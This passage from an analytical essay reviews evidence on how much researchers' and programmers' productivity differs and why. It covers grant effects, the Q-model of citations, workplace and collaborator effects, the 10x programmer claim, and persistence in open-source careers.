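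The effect also looks smaller in a later replication, which used 109,624 applications to 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America. Of the applicants who had won an early-career grant, 26% later won a grant for more senior researchers, compared with 15% of those who had not. Among applicants near the threshold, the figures were 20% and 18%, a gap that chance might explain. A statistical model of the whole group, which tried to allow for differences in quality, did find an advantage for early winners. This was mainly because they applied more often, and reviewers did not seem to favour them.

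Rejection might even help some people. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) found that narrow losers who applied again had more highly cited work than narrow winners. The replication found the same pattern but gave a less encouraging explanation: losers may be especially likely to apply again if their work is already doing well.

Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues (2016), in *Cumulative Advantage*, tested the idea across occupations. They used 229 datasets on individual output, from scientists to bank tellers, to test which features of a job correlated with heavier tails. Tails were heavier in jobs where past output makes further output easier (a correlation of 0.28), where a few people can take resources from the rest (0.31) and where workers have more autonomy (0.22). Tails were lighter in jobs that limit how much one person can produce (0.23). More complex jobs did not have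 clearly heavier tails.

These correlations are modest, and even the largest explains only about a tenth of the variation between data sets. Aguinis and colleagues also compared final distributions of output instead of following people over time, so they did not observe anyone's advantage growing. A reviewer objected that mixing beginners with veterans would by itself create a heavy tail. Aguinis and colleagues responded with data on college football players in the same year of study, which showed tails about as heavy. Football may be a poor guide to research, however.

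Among 219 call-centre workers, the busiest made 1.9 times as many calls per hour as the median worker, but the one who brought in the most revenue per hour brought in 6.7 times the median. There are only so many calls anyone can make in an hour, but one call can lead to a very large sale. The larger difference in revenue may simply reflect this higher limit on what one person can bring in, and it doesn't require any advantage to build up over time.

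### Markets that reward the best

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) how small differences in talent can lead to very large differences in income. This happens when buyers prefer one excellent performance to several mediocre ones, and when a performer can serve a larger audience at little extra cost. Recorded music meets both conditions, whereas a cook or a mail carrier can serve only a limited number of people each day.

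Suppose two singers release albums at the same price, and all 10,000 listeners think one album is 2% better. If each listener buys one album, the better singer sells 10,000 copies and the other sells none. Without the better singer, the listeners would have bought the other album, which is 98% as good. So the better singer makes every sale but adds only 2% of the value of 10,000 albums, or the value of 200. Real listeners have different tastes, so the other singer would sell some copies, but the gap in sales would still be larger than the gap in quality.

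Citations can depend on rank in the same way. Any number of people can read a paper, and an author who needs to cite a method usually cites the best-known paper on it, even if another is nearly as good. If two groups publish the same result a month apart, the first might get 1,000 citations and the second 100. But the first group only made the result available a month earlier, which doesn't make its contribution ten times as large.

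Citations still have some value despite this objection. A 2% improvement in a method that thousands of people use can be worth a lot, and the next group may be ten years behind instead of a month.

The physicists in Sinatra's data give a rough idea of how much rank could matter. Their σ is about 0.57 for papers and 0.85 for citations. If the number of papers a physicist writes is unrelated to how many citations each one gets, it accounts for about 45% of the variance in log citations. Citations per paper account for the other 55%, and they depend on quality and luck as well as rank. Even if rank explained all of that 55%, physicists would still differ substantially in how many papers they write.

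### Why pay differs from productivity

According to *Productivity of a Scientist*, Shockley observed that the best-paid laboratory staff earned at most 50% to 100% more than their peers, although their output differed many times over. He thought a laboratory could gain by hiring a few of the most productive people and paying them much more. Employers have reasons not to do this, including fairness and keeping colleagues cooperative.

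Competition for leading AI researchers has since produced much larger gaps in pay. In the summer of 2025, *The New York Times* reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $125 million over four years. When he declined, the company raised its offer to about $250 million. His ability had presumably not doubled between the two offers, so the increase mostly reflects his bargaining position and how badly Meta wanted him.

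An offer of this size can make commercial sense even if the researcher is only slightly better than the next candidate. If a company spends $10 billion a year on computing, someone who makes that computing 1% more useful is worth $100 million a year to it. At an organisation that spends $10 million, the same improvement is worth $100,000. Similarly, in Kremer's model, mistakes cost more when workers use more capital. High pay may therefore reflect the resources a person controls more than how far they outperform others.

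Companies may also pay to keep a researcher away from a competitor, which can benefit the company without adding to the total amount of research. Fairness can make pay gaps smaller than productivity gaps, and competition can make them larger, so salaries are not a good way to estimate σ.

### What this means for choosing work

If skills multiply, a person's weakest step usually deserves the most attention. Improving any step by 10% raises output by 10%, but a weak step has more room to improve. Raising the chance of success at one step from 20% to 30% increases output by half, while going from 80% to 90% at another increases it by only an eighth. *Leaky Pipelines*, an article on processes with many steps, adds that once someone has improved several steps, the remaining ones become a severe bottleneck.

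The weak step may be non-technical. An ecologist's blog post, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, points out that two of the eight hurdles, submitting a paper and revising it, are largely about coping with rejection. Readers of the post added that collaborators can make up for a weakness. For example, someone who succeeds at finding a good problem 90% of the time, but at writing only 20% of the time, clears both hurdles 18% of the time. With a co-author who succeeds at writing 80% of the time, that rises to 72%. A person with one serious weakness may therefore be an excellent fit for a team that covers it, even if they are a poor fit for independent research.

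If success builds on itself, early success is a good reason to stay in a field, even for someone who doubts they deserved it. A narrow rejection is weak evidence of low ability, and it often makes sense to apply again, since some of the gap between winners and losers arises because losers stop applying. But a grant benefits the world less than it benefits the winner, because the same money would have paid for someone else's research.

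When rewards depend on rank, much of a top researcher's measured lead is not extra value. The value someone adds by being the best in a crowded field depends on how good the second-best person's work would be and how much later it would arrive. If a rival would publish the same result next month, being first may greatly help the researcher's career but do very little for anyone else. The same skill could do far more good on a problem that nobody else is close to solving, even if the paper gets fewer citations.

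## How much of the difference is the person, and how much is luck or workplace?

Someone choosing a career needs to know where a top researcher's lead came from. If it came from ability, it will probably last, and other people may be able to predict it. If it came from luck, there is no reason to expect it to continue, and if it came from working in a large laboratory, it may disappear when the researcher leaves.

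### Separating ability from luck

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tried to separate ability from luck. They used the records of the 2,887 physicists whose papers and citations gave the σ values of 0.57 and 0.85, and counted the citations each paper received from *Physical Review* journals in its first ten years.

They began with a model in which physicists differ only in how many papers they write. The impact of each paper comes from the same lottery for everyone, so a prolific physicist has more chances of a big success but no better odds on any one paper. This model failed two tests. It gave the wrong relationship between how many papers physicists wrote and how many citations their best one received. It also couldn't explain why physicists with the most successful single papers tended to have well-cited other papers too.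 *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (Simkin, 2021) found a mistake in the second test. Correcting it makes the failure much smaller, though a model with personal differences still fits better.

In that better model, the Q-model,

impact of a paper = Q × p.

Q is a personal factor that stays the same throughout a career, and p is luck, which is drawn at random for each paper. If two physicists have equally lucky projects and one has twice the Q, that physicist's paper gets twice the citations. Sinatra and colleagues estimate Q by averaging the logarithms of the citation counts of a person's papers, so one huge success barely changes it. Three physicists who had each written about 100 papers had Q values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49, so the first physicist's typical paper received nearly seven times as many citations as the third's.

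The model treats luck, Q and the number of papers as log-normal. Sinatra and colleagues estimated how much each of them varies:

| Factor | Variance of its logarithm | Log spread | Effect of being one standard deviation above the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck on one paper (p) | 0.93 | 0.96 | 2.6 times the citations |
| Personal factor (Q) | 0.21 | 0.46 | 1.6 times the citations per paper |
| Number of papers (N) | 0.33 | 0.57 | 1.8 times the papers |

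Luck was unrelated to the other two factors. Q and the number of papers had a covariance of 0.09 (a correlation of about 0.34), so physicists who wrote more papers also tended to write somewhat better-cited ones.

A high Q makes extra papers more valuable. After about 100 papers, a physicist with a Q of 1.2 can expect their most-cited paper to have 30 citations, while one with a Q of 10 can expect 250. Doubling the number of papers raises that expected count by only seven for the first physicist but by more than 50 for the second.

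### Why luck matters less over a career

Taking logarithms turns Q × p into a sum, and the variances of unrelated quantities add, so the variance for a single paper is 0.93 + 0.21 = 1.14. Luck accounts for 0.93 of that, or 82%, so one highly cited paper is weak evidence about its author.

Good and bad luck partly cancel over several papers. If someone writes n papers, the luck in their average log citations has a variance of 0.93/n, while the variance of Q stays at 0.21. The table shows how quickly a record becomes informative about Q if the model is right.

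| Papers in the record | Share of variance due to luck | Correlation between the record and Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 47% | 0.73 |
| 10 | 31% | 0.83 |
| 28 (the median physicist) | 14% | 0.93 |
| 100 | 4% | 0.98 |

Total citations over a career are roughly Q times the number of papers, times an average amount of luck that is similar for everyone. The variance of the logarithm of Q × N is

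0.21 + 0.33 + 2 × 0.09 = 0.72,

and its square root gives a σ of 0.85. The covariance counts twice because a high Q and a large number of papers tend to go together. For a physicist with 28 papers, the remaining luck would add only about 0.05 to the variance.

In this model's fitted variances, the number of papers contributes 0.33 and Q only 0.21. That doesn't support Daniel and Todd's conclusion from the model that total citations differ mainly because of Q.

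"Luck" here means only what changes from one paper to the next. If a physicist happened to enter a field just before it took off and benefited for decades, the model would count that good luck as a high Q. The model also doesn't separate ability from luck in how many papers someone writes, though illness or a lost grant can reduce that number. And it assumes that luck on one paper is independent of luck on the next. Daniel and Todd cite later research which found that scientists' most successful papers tend to come close together, in which case luck takes longer to average out.

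The share of luck also depends on who is in the sample. Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, fitted the same model to 28 creative fields, including 14 in science. Luck explained between 52% (theoretical computer science) and 56% (space science and astronomy) of the variance in a single paper's impact, well below the 82% for the physicists. One likely reason is that the physicists had all spent at least 20 years in research, so they probably differed less from one another than the 1.2 million scientists in the later study.

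Q seems stable. Sinatra and colleagues compared the first and second halves of the careers of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers. For 95% of them, Q changed no more than it would have if their papers had come in a random order. Forecasts were less successful. Sinatra and colleagues used the first 20 papers of each prolific physicist to predict their h-index, the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. After 40 papers, the actual h-index was within two standard deviations of the forecast for 71% of them, compared with the 95% or so expected if the model's uncertainty estimates were right.

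Even these forecasts had an advantage that an employer wouldn't have. Daniel and Todd point out that an h-index includes citations to papers the person has already written, and those citations are easier to predict than the success of new papers. Sinatra's measure also needs ten years of citations for each paper, so an estimate based on someone's first six years of work isn't available until year 16.

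### Does Q measure ability?

Sinatra and colleagues describe Q as a scientist's ability to make the most of available knowledge, but they observed only citations. Simkin (2020), in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, argued that Q is closer to a talent for marketing. Among books on Goodreads, the number of ratings, which measures popularity, had a correlation of only 0.02 with the average rating. Simkin also calculated a correlation of 0.19 between Q and winning a Nobel prize. By his estimate, the sample of physicists included 25 Nobel laureates, and only 5 of them were among the 25 physicists with the highest Q.

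He later withdrew that figure. It came from sorting physicists into two groups on each measure, laureates or not and top 25 or not, which throws away most of the information. Two measures can agree fairly well overall and still pick out mostly different people at the top. In *The correlation coefficient between citation metrics and winning a Nobel or Abel Prize* (Simkin, 2021), he estimated that Q and the Nobel committee's judgement would need a correlation of 0.65 (95% range 0.54 to 0.74) to produce the laureates' actual ranks.

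Simkin treats Q as the product of true achievement, as the Nobel committee judges it, and an unrelated factor such as self-promotion. With a correlation of 0.65, achievement accounts for 0.65², or 42%, of the variance in log Q, and its log spread is 0.30 instead of 0.46. Replacing Q with achievement alone would reduce the σ for career output from 0.85 to between about 0.65 and 0.77, depending on how much of the link between Q and the number of papers is due to achievement. This is a moderate reduction, and physicists would still differ a great deal. The committee is also an imperfect judge, since it rewards particular discoveries and may notice famous people more.

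Simkin's other objection is that a stable Q could arise without any differences in ability. He cites an estimate, based on how misprints spread between reference lists, that about 80% of citations are copied from other papers. He simulated 1,000 equally able scientists who each wrote 25 papers. Authors who already had more citations were more likely to have their papers copied into new reference lists, a form of cumulative advantage. In over half of the simulations, at least one scientist wrote three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. If citations were a pure lottery, the chance of this would be 0.2%.

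The simulation shows that reputation alone could produce something that looks like Q, but not how much of the real Q arises this way. The correlation with Nobel prizes suggests that reputation isn't the whole explanation. Sinatra and colleagues say they don't know how Q depends on a scientist's education, current institution or field, and that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected such factors. They did find that leaving out any single collaborator made little difference to a scientist's Q.

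### What the workplace contributes

Researchers at prestigious universities publish more, either because those universities hire better people or because they make people more productive. *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment* (Way, Morgan and colleagues, 2019) tested the two explanations on 2,453 computer scientists from all 205 doctorate-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada.

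Way and colleagues first matched people who worked at similarly prestigious departments but had trained at departments of different prestige. In the five years after hiring, those with more prestigious doctorates published no more papers than the people they were matched with, although they received about 300 more citations. The researchers then formed 194 pairs of people who had similar training and publication records before they were hired but took jobs at departments of different prestige. Over the next five years, the person at the more prestigious department published 5.1 more papers on average and received 344 more citations.

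Selection seems to explain little of the gap between departments. For every ten places a department rose in the ranking, its new recruits had published only 0.28 more papers in the five years before they arrived. Prestigious departments kept about the same proportion of their new staff as other departments, so they weren't raising their averages by dismissing less productive people.

The effect of the working environment on early-career productivity is small compared with the differences between individuals. Way and colleagues conclude that environment drives productivity, which is a reasonable reading of the gap between departments. But the person at the more prestigious department published more in only 57% of matched pairs, where chance would give 50%. If output followed a bell curve, that would be an advantage of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Some of even this advantage may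 be due to the person, because hiring committees see things that the matching can't include, such as reference letters and how well someone talks about their plans.

Much of the workplace effect probably comes from having more people to do the work. Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022), in *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, combined employment, publication and survey data on 78,802 faculty members at 262 American institutions. Prestigious universities have more funded doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, so their professors lead larger groups and put their names on more papers. The members of these groups were no more productive than people elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues also compared matched researchers who moved in mid-career to places with more of this labour and to places with less, as described in *Young Male and Female Scientists*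 (2023), a study of the scientific workforce.

This makes a professor's paper count a poor measure of personal productivity. If everyone is equally productive, a professor who leads ten people will appear to produce about twice as much as one who leads five. A researcher can get this advantage by choosing a well-funded employer, but as with grants, the world gains less from it than the researcher does.

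Collaborators have a similar effect. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists*, studied 198,202 mid-career researchers in six scientific and technical fields. They assumed that the rate at which two people publish together is the sum of their personal rates, and fitted these rates to the whole network of first and last authors. The personal rates followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.39 papers a year and a standard deviation of 0.15. Someone at the 90th percentile therefore had only 1.5 times the median rate, compared with 2.1 times for the physicists' raw paper counts. A researcher's total number of papers correlated at 0.21 with their own rate and at 0.70 with their number of highly productive co-authors.

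These figures probably understate personal differences, because people who write many papers have more chances to gain productive co-authors, and attracting and managing collaborators is partly a skill. Li and colleagues also found that the personal tendency to write highly cited papers remained very unequal after they adjusted for collaborators, with a standard deviation twice the mean.

Other evidence suggests that the person matters more. *The European research elite* (2025), a survey of academics in 11 countries, found that institutional conditions did relatively little to predict who was highly productive. It interprets this as support for the "sacred spark" theory that some people have a much stronger inner drive to do research than others. But the survey asked academics about their institutions rather than measuring how many students and postdocs work for them, so its result doesn't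 contradict that of Zhang and colleagues.

The stability of a person's output can't settle the question either. *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes* (2024), which followed 320,000 late-career scientists, found that people tend to enter a high or low productivity class early and stay there. Lasting ability would produce this pattern, but so would a lasting position in a good department, and publication records don't show what it was like to work there.

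The workplace may matter more to people at the start of their careers, who depend on a supervisor. *Do successful PhD outcomes reflect the research environment rather than academic ability?* (Belavy, Owen and Livingston, 2020) studied doctoral students at one Australian university. Students with experienced, research-intensive supervisors in the university's priority areas published more, received more citations and dropped out less often. These supervisors may have attracted better students, so supervision may not have caused the whole difference.

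### Differences that are visible early

A better test of personal differences would measure people before they had jobs, collaborators or reputations. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, came close by following 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. The contest gives school students six problems worth seven points each. Results are comparable across countries, and the sample includes people who never became mathematicians. Only about 22% later earned a doctorate in mathematics.

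Higher scores went with more mathematical research later, even though everyone in the sample was already among the best young mathematicians in their country. Daniel and Todd quote an earlier version of the study, in which each extra point went with 2.6% more publications and 4.5% more citations. A ten-point advantage would then predict about 1.3 times as many papers and 1.6 times as many citations. Gold medallists were also 50 times as likely as people with doctorates from the top ten mathematics departments to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

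A medal might itself help by getting the winner into a better university. Agarwal and Gaule checked by comparing people just above and just below the score needed for a medal. They concluded in a 2018 draft of the study that the scores mostly reflect underlying talent, and that success leading to more success doesn't explain the link.

"Talent" here means the ability to solve problems as a teenager, which could come from practice as well as from innate ability. The study therefore shows that some differences are visible early, but not that people are born with them. Mathematical research also resembles a mathematics contest more than most jobs resemble any test, so other fields may have no predictor this good.

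In the same study, participants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than participants from high-income countries with the same score. By the figures above, coming from a low-income country reduced publications by about as much as scoring 16 points lower, out of a possible 42.

### From past differences to forecasts

The usual figures for unequal output describe past differences, but a person choosing a job has only a forecast. How much they can expect to gain from choosing a job that seems to suit them therefore depends on the predictive correlation, r, between forecast and actual log performance.

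Suppose that forecasts and log performance both follow bell curves. Let z be a person's standard score on the forecast, so that z is 1.28 for someone forecast to be at the 90th percentile. Their actual standard score will be

r × z + √(1 − r²) × e,

where e stands for everything the forecast missed. It averages zero, has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to the forecast. Simkin uses the same equation to relate Q to the Nobel committee's judgement. If r is 1, the forecast is perfect and e drops out. If r is 0, the forecast is useless and only e remains.

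Multiplying the actual standard score by σ gives log performance, and taking the exponential gives performance. The part that contains e is the same on average for everyone, so it cancels when we compare two people. Someone with a forecast of z can therefore expect to produce

exp(rσz) times as much

as someone forecast to be at the median. Using exp(σz) instead would treat the forecast as perfect. With a σ of 1 and an r of 0.4, a person forecast to be at the 90th percentile can expect to produce exp(0.4 × 1 × 1.28), or about 1.7 times as much as a person forecast to be at the median, instead of 3.6 times.

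| Predictive correlation r | σ = 0.6 | σ = 0.85 | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 1 (perfect forecast) | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 5.3 |

The table shows the expected output of someone forecast to be at the 90th percentile, divided by the expected output of someone forecast to be at the median. When r is 0.4, this ratio is only 1.9 even if σ is 1.3, the high estimate from professors' beliefs about their own productivity.

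Forecasts are also much less heavy-tailed than results, because their log spread is rσ instead of σ. If σ is 0.85, the top 1% of researchers produce 7.0% of the total, but with an r of 0.4, the 1% with the best forecasts can expect to produce only 2.4%. Daniel and Todd give a related example in which performance is intelligence multiplied by luck, and we can measure only intelligence. The distribution of predicted performance then has the same shape as the distribution of intelligence. If intelligence follows a bell curve, so does predicted performance, even if luck makes the results heavy-tailed.

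A correlation of 0.4 still leaves individual outcomes very uncertain. Someone forecast to be at the 90th percentile has about a 20% chance of reaching the top tenth, twice that of a person picked at random. They also have about a 29% chance of falling below the median. Trying the work can improve the forecast. In the Q-model, going from one paper to five raises the correlation between a physicist's record and their Q from 0.43 to 0.73, although the citations take years to accumulate.

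## Are engineers as unequal as researchers?

Many jobs in AI safety are engineering jobs, and engineers rarely leave a record as convenient as a list of papers. The best-known claim about them is that some programmers are ten times as productive as others. People often repeat it without saying who the others are, which matters because someone who produces ten times as much as the worst programmer in a company may produce only three times as much as the median one.

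### Where "ten times" came from

The claim goes back to *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968), which reports an experiment designed to test whether programmers worked faster online or offline. Working online, which programmers were starting to do in the 1960s, meant typing at a terminal and getting an immediate response. Working offline, the older method, meant handing in a program and waiting for the results.

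They asked 12 programmers, with an average of seven years' experience, to write and debug two programs. Algebra had to calculate the value of equations that a user typed in, and Maze had to find the only path through a 20-by-20 maze. Half the programmers debugged Algebra online and Maze offline, and the other half did the reverse. When working offline, programmers waited two hours for each result.

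Online debugging was faster, but the differences between people were more striking. The slowest programmer spent 170 hours debugging the Algebra program and the fastest spent 6, a ratio of 28:1. For the Maze program, the times were 26 hours and 1 hour.

The 28:1 ratio mixes people who worked online with people who worked offline, and the offline hours include time spent waiting for the computer. Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, found that the ratio falls to 14:1 among people who used the same method. Three of the 12 programmers, including the two slowest, wrote in assembly language, which spells out the machine's individual instructions, instead of the recommended higher-level language. Without those three, the largest gap is 9.5:1. Dickey (1981), in *Programmer variability*, noted that only 8 of the 12 already knew the recommended language and that one group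 had 4.6 times as much online experience as the other. After allowing for such problems, he attributed a ratio of about 5:1 to the programmers themselves.

Even a correct ratio of slowest to fastest is a poor measure of how much people differ, because it grows with the size of the group. Jørgensen (2023), in *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, gives an example in which the log spread, σ, is 0.5. In a group of five, the most productive person would be about 4 times as productive as the least. In a group of thirty with the same spread, the ratio would be about 9.

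Sackman and colleagues were more worried about slow programmers than about finding exceptional ones. A single slow programmer could use as much time or money as 5, 10 or 20 good ones.

### Less fragile comparisons

Prechelt collected working times from 61 experiments, or parts of experiments, with 614 participants. The median time of the slowest quarter was typically two to three times that of the fastest quarter, and the median time of the slower half was typically about twice that of the faster half. He recommended these two ratios, which one very slow person can't distort in a large enough group. Working times varied more for programming than for most other kinds of work.

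Both ratios convert to σ if times are log-normal. The medians of the fastest and slowest quarters are then 2.30 standard deviations apart in log time, so ratios of 2 to 3 give a σ of 0.30 to 0.48. The medians of the faster and slower halves are 1.35 standard deviations apart, so a ratio of 2 gives a σ of 0.51. A field study of 166 professional developers, which Prechelt cites, found a ratio of 1.9 between the halves, which gives a σ of 0.48.

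These values could be too low for working programmers, since most of Prechelt's participants were students with similar training. Participants in many of the experiments could also stop before their work was correct, so some fast times reflect careless work.

*Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) shows how much the measured gap between programmers depends on the choice of ratio. Among people who solved the same problem in Java, the slowest took 17 times as long as the fastest, but the 75th percentile of times was only 2.55 times the 25th. The 90th percentile was 3.7 times the median, and *Vignettes* concludes from this that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones. But programmers at the 90th percentile of working time are slow, so this ratio shows how far slow programmers fall behind the median, not how far good ones are ahead of it.

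### One company's output over 12 years

Laboratory tasks last hours, but G. E. Bryan's *Not All Programmers Are Created Equal* (1994) used 12 years of records from almost 200 programmers who worked on the same software at one company. Jørgensen reports that the most productive quarter completed 77% of the tasks and that one person completed 8.3%, about 17 times the mean. A log-normal distribution would need a σ between about 1.2 and 1.4 to produce these shares, well above the values for physicists' papers and citations.

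However, Bryan counted completed tasks, not tasks per hour. Some people worked on the system only part of the time, and someone who stayed for 12 years could finish far more than an equally fast colleague who left after one. But differences in length of service probably don't explain the whole gap. If everyone worked at the same speed and their time on the system were spread evenly between zero and 12 years, the top quarter would complete 44% of the tasks. Part-time work and differences in the size of tasks could account for some of the rest. Managers may also have given the best programmers the most work.

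### The same programmer on ten tasks

Most early studies timed each person on one or two tasks, so they couldn't separate a programmer who is usually fast from one having a good day. William Nichols addressed this in a 2019 study, which he summarises in *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020). He used records from a course that teaches software developers to measure their own work. Of about 3,800 people who took it between 2000 and 2006, he selected the 494 who programmed in C and completed all ten exercises. Most were professionals.

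Everyone received the same ten specifications, mostly for programs that count lines of code or do statistical calculations. The instructions explained the mathematics, and each program had to pass a set of tests. A typical exercise took a few hours. Nichols divided each person's time by the group's average time for the same exercise, so harder exercises didn't make anyone look slow.

On a single exercise, the slowest programmer took up to 55 times as long as the fastest. Over all ten exercises combined, the ratio was about 17, and half the programmers were within a factor of 2 of one another. Very slow results widened the range more than very fast ones did.

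The same programmers were rarely the fastest or slowest on every exercise. When Nichols ranked all 494 on each exercise, the average gap between a person's best and worst rank was 249 places, about half the full range. 482 of them beat the average time at least once, and 415 were slower than average at least once. Nichols concluded that about half the variation came from differences between people and half from differences in the same person's performance from task to task. A programmer who finishes one task ten times as fast as a colleague may therefore be only slightly faster on the next.

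Jørgensen analysed the same records using the logarithm of productivity, where productivity is one divided by the time taken. This gives a somewhat larger role to the person:

| Source of variation | Variance of log productivity | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between programmers | 0.22 | 63% |
| Differences within one programmer from task to task | 0.13 | 37% |

The lasting σ is the square root of 0.22, or 0.47. On a single task, the two variances add to 0.35, which gives a σ of 0.59. A smaller data set, in which 20 experienced Norwegian professionals each completed the same five tasks, gives a lasting σ of 0.36. The difference from Nichols's estimate is probably due in part to taking logarithms, which gives less weight to a few very slow results.

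With a lasting σ of 0.47, a programmer at the 90th percentile is 1.8 times as productive as the median one, and only about one person in two million would be at least ten times as productive as the median. Yet in a group of 494 people, the most productive would typically be about 17 times as productive as the least, which is very close to the ratio over the whole course. The gap between the extremes can therefore be large even when the differences among everyone else are fairly ordinary.

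Nichols advises managers not to rank programmers by individual productivity because the measurements are mostly noise. That's good advice when managers have results from only one task, or when two people are similarly productive, but it's too pessimistic when they have results from ten tasks. If Jørgensen's variances are right, productivity on one task correlates at 0.79 with a person's lasting productivity, and average productivity over ten tasks correlates at 0.97. In the Q-model of physicists' careers, one paper's citations correlate at only 0.43 with the personal factor. Programming tests may therefore be more informative than early papers, though these exercises were short and similar, so they predict one another better than they would predict performance in a real job.

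Experience didn't make people faster in these records. Jørgensen found a correlation of −0.27 between years of experience and productivity, and no clear tendency for differences between programmers to grow with experience. This counts against the idea that early success makes programmers steadily more productive, although Jørgensen compared different people at different stages rather than following the same people over time. In *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering*, Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues (2021) extended the data to 1,356 developers using five languages. They also found that experience didn't raise output, and they found no clear support for the belief that individual performance varies considerably.

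### The case for large differences

The writer Steve McConnell has defended the tenfold claim for years. In *What Does 10x Mean?*, he calls a tenfold difference between programmers with the same experience one of the most replicated results in research on software engineering. Laurent Bossavit checked the studies McConnell cited and said they didn't support the claim. In Construx's *Origins of 10X*, McConnell accepts that the 1968 experiment had flaws but replies that a large gap remains after allowing for them.

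His claim is reasonable as a comparison of the best and worst people in a group. With the single-task σ of 0.59, the best and worst of only 25 people would typically differ by a factor of ten. People often take the claim to mean that the best person produces ten times as much as the median, which doesn't follow.

A better argument for the importance of excellent programmers is that they stand out more when we measure output instead of time. Suppose the median programmer takes 8 hours to do a task, a fast one takes 2 and a slow one takes 32. The slow programmer takes 24 hours longer than the median, while the fast one saves only 6. But in a 32-hour week, the fast programmer finishes 16 tasks, the median one 4 and the slow one 1, so the fast programmer is now much further from the median. Jørgensen notes that time matters more to someone hiring for a single task, and output more to someone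 filling a permanent job. Excellent programmers can therefore still be important even though Nichols found that slow results dominate the range.

Studies that time people on the same task also tend to use tasks that nearly everyone can finish. In another of Jørgensen's data sets, 100 professional developers tried five tasks. On the easiest, 96 produced an acceptable solution, but only 15 did so on the hardest. Among those 15, the 90th percentile of productivity was 1.26 times the 10th, the smallest ratio for any task. That ratio excludes the 85 who failed, so the task that best separated the developers appeared to show the least inequality.

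Longer work may also widen the gaps. Jørgensen studied 16 developers who each built the same small web application, which took 41 hours on average. All had satisfied previous clients and passed a trial task, so they should have been more alike than most developers, but the 90–10 ratio was still 3.84, which corresponds to a σ of 0.52. According to a discussion in Communications of the ACM, hiring one strong programmer avoids the work of coordinating five mediocre ones. Five people form ten pairs who may need to keep each other informed, and tests of people working alone don't measure that extra work.

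### Lasting advantage in open-source careers

Open-source software is code that anyone can read and reuse, and it leaves a record of what happens to work after its author finishes it. In *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) used this record to ask whether programmers' careers resemble scientists' careers. They studied public activity from 2015 to 2025 on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, for 908,417 people who had contributed to packages, which are pieces of software that other programs can build on.

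The researchers treated one person's contribution to one project as a work, like a scientist's paper. They measured its impact by the number of other packages that had come to depend on the project five years later, directly or through one other package. They divided credit by each contributor's share of the changes to the code, then compared each work with others from the same year and programming community. The main analysis used about 14,000 people with at least five works each, and the researchers repeated it on a separate group of similar size.

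If someone's works tend to have similar impact, the person may have a lasting advantage, or one success may temporarily help the next by attracting attention. Ibrahim and Zaki call the second possibility momentum. They separate the two by comparing works that are close together in a career with works that are far apart. The correlation between the impacts of works k places apart is

r(k) = A + B × ρᵏ.

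Here A is the lasting part, B measures the strength of momentum, and ρ is the fraction of momentum that remains after each further work. (This ρ isn't the correlation between a person's performance in two roles.) Suppose A is 0.2, B is 0.4 and ρ is 0.5. Neighbouring works then have a correlation of 0.4, and works two places apart have a correlation of 0.3. As works get further apart, the correlation falls towards 0.2, because momentum fades and only the lasting part remains.

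In the real data, A was 0.25 in both groups, so a lasting personal factor explained about a quarter of the variance in a work's impact. That is close to the 18% that Q explains for a single physics paper. The lasting factor made up about 19% of A + B, hence the conclusion that it accounts for about a fifth of the persistence in impact.

That fraction is a weak basis for judging how much of a programmer's success will last. A + B is the correlation the formula gives for works zero places apart, but different works are always at least one place apart. Here it is about 1.3, although a real correlation can't exceed 1. The lasting factor must therefore explain at least a quarter of the correlation between neighbouring works. The estimate also depends on how Ibrahim and Zaki handled a gap in the dependency records between January 2020 and August 2022. They first filled it with values estimated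 from the records on either side, which can look like momentum. When they left out careers that relied on those estimates, the fraction rose to 100% in one group and 35% in the other. They consider it well established that a lasting factor exists, but not how much of the persistence it explains.

The lasting factor includes reputation and a good position in the network of projects as well as skill, and the many works that no other package uses make it look smaller than it is. A short record is a poor guide to it. Among people with at least three works, average impact in one random half of a career correlated at only 0.29 with average impact in the other half. Among those with at least ten, the correlation was 0.53.

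Ibrahim and Zaki then checked whether the lasting factor became more or less important after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They followed 421 people with enough works both before 2020 and from 2023 onwards. The factor's share of variance rose by 0.09. But in a comparison group who had started in 2015 or 2016, it also rose by 0.06 after July 2017, long before ChatGPT. The difference between the two rises is 0.03, with a 95% range from −0.22 to +0.23. This allows for ageing only roughly, because the comparison group was earlier in their careers. When Ibrahim and Zaki instead compared each person's works from 2023 onwards with the same number of that person's late works from before 2020, the rise disappeared. The range was just as wide, so the study could have missed a change nearly as large as the factor itself. It also had no data on who used AI, which makes it much weaker evidence about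 AI tools than experiments that give an assistant to some programmers but not others.

### What the measures leave out

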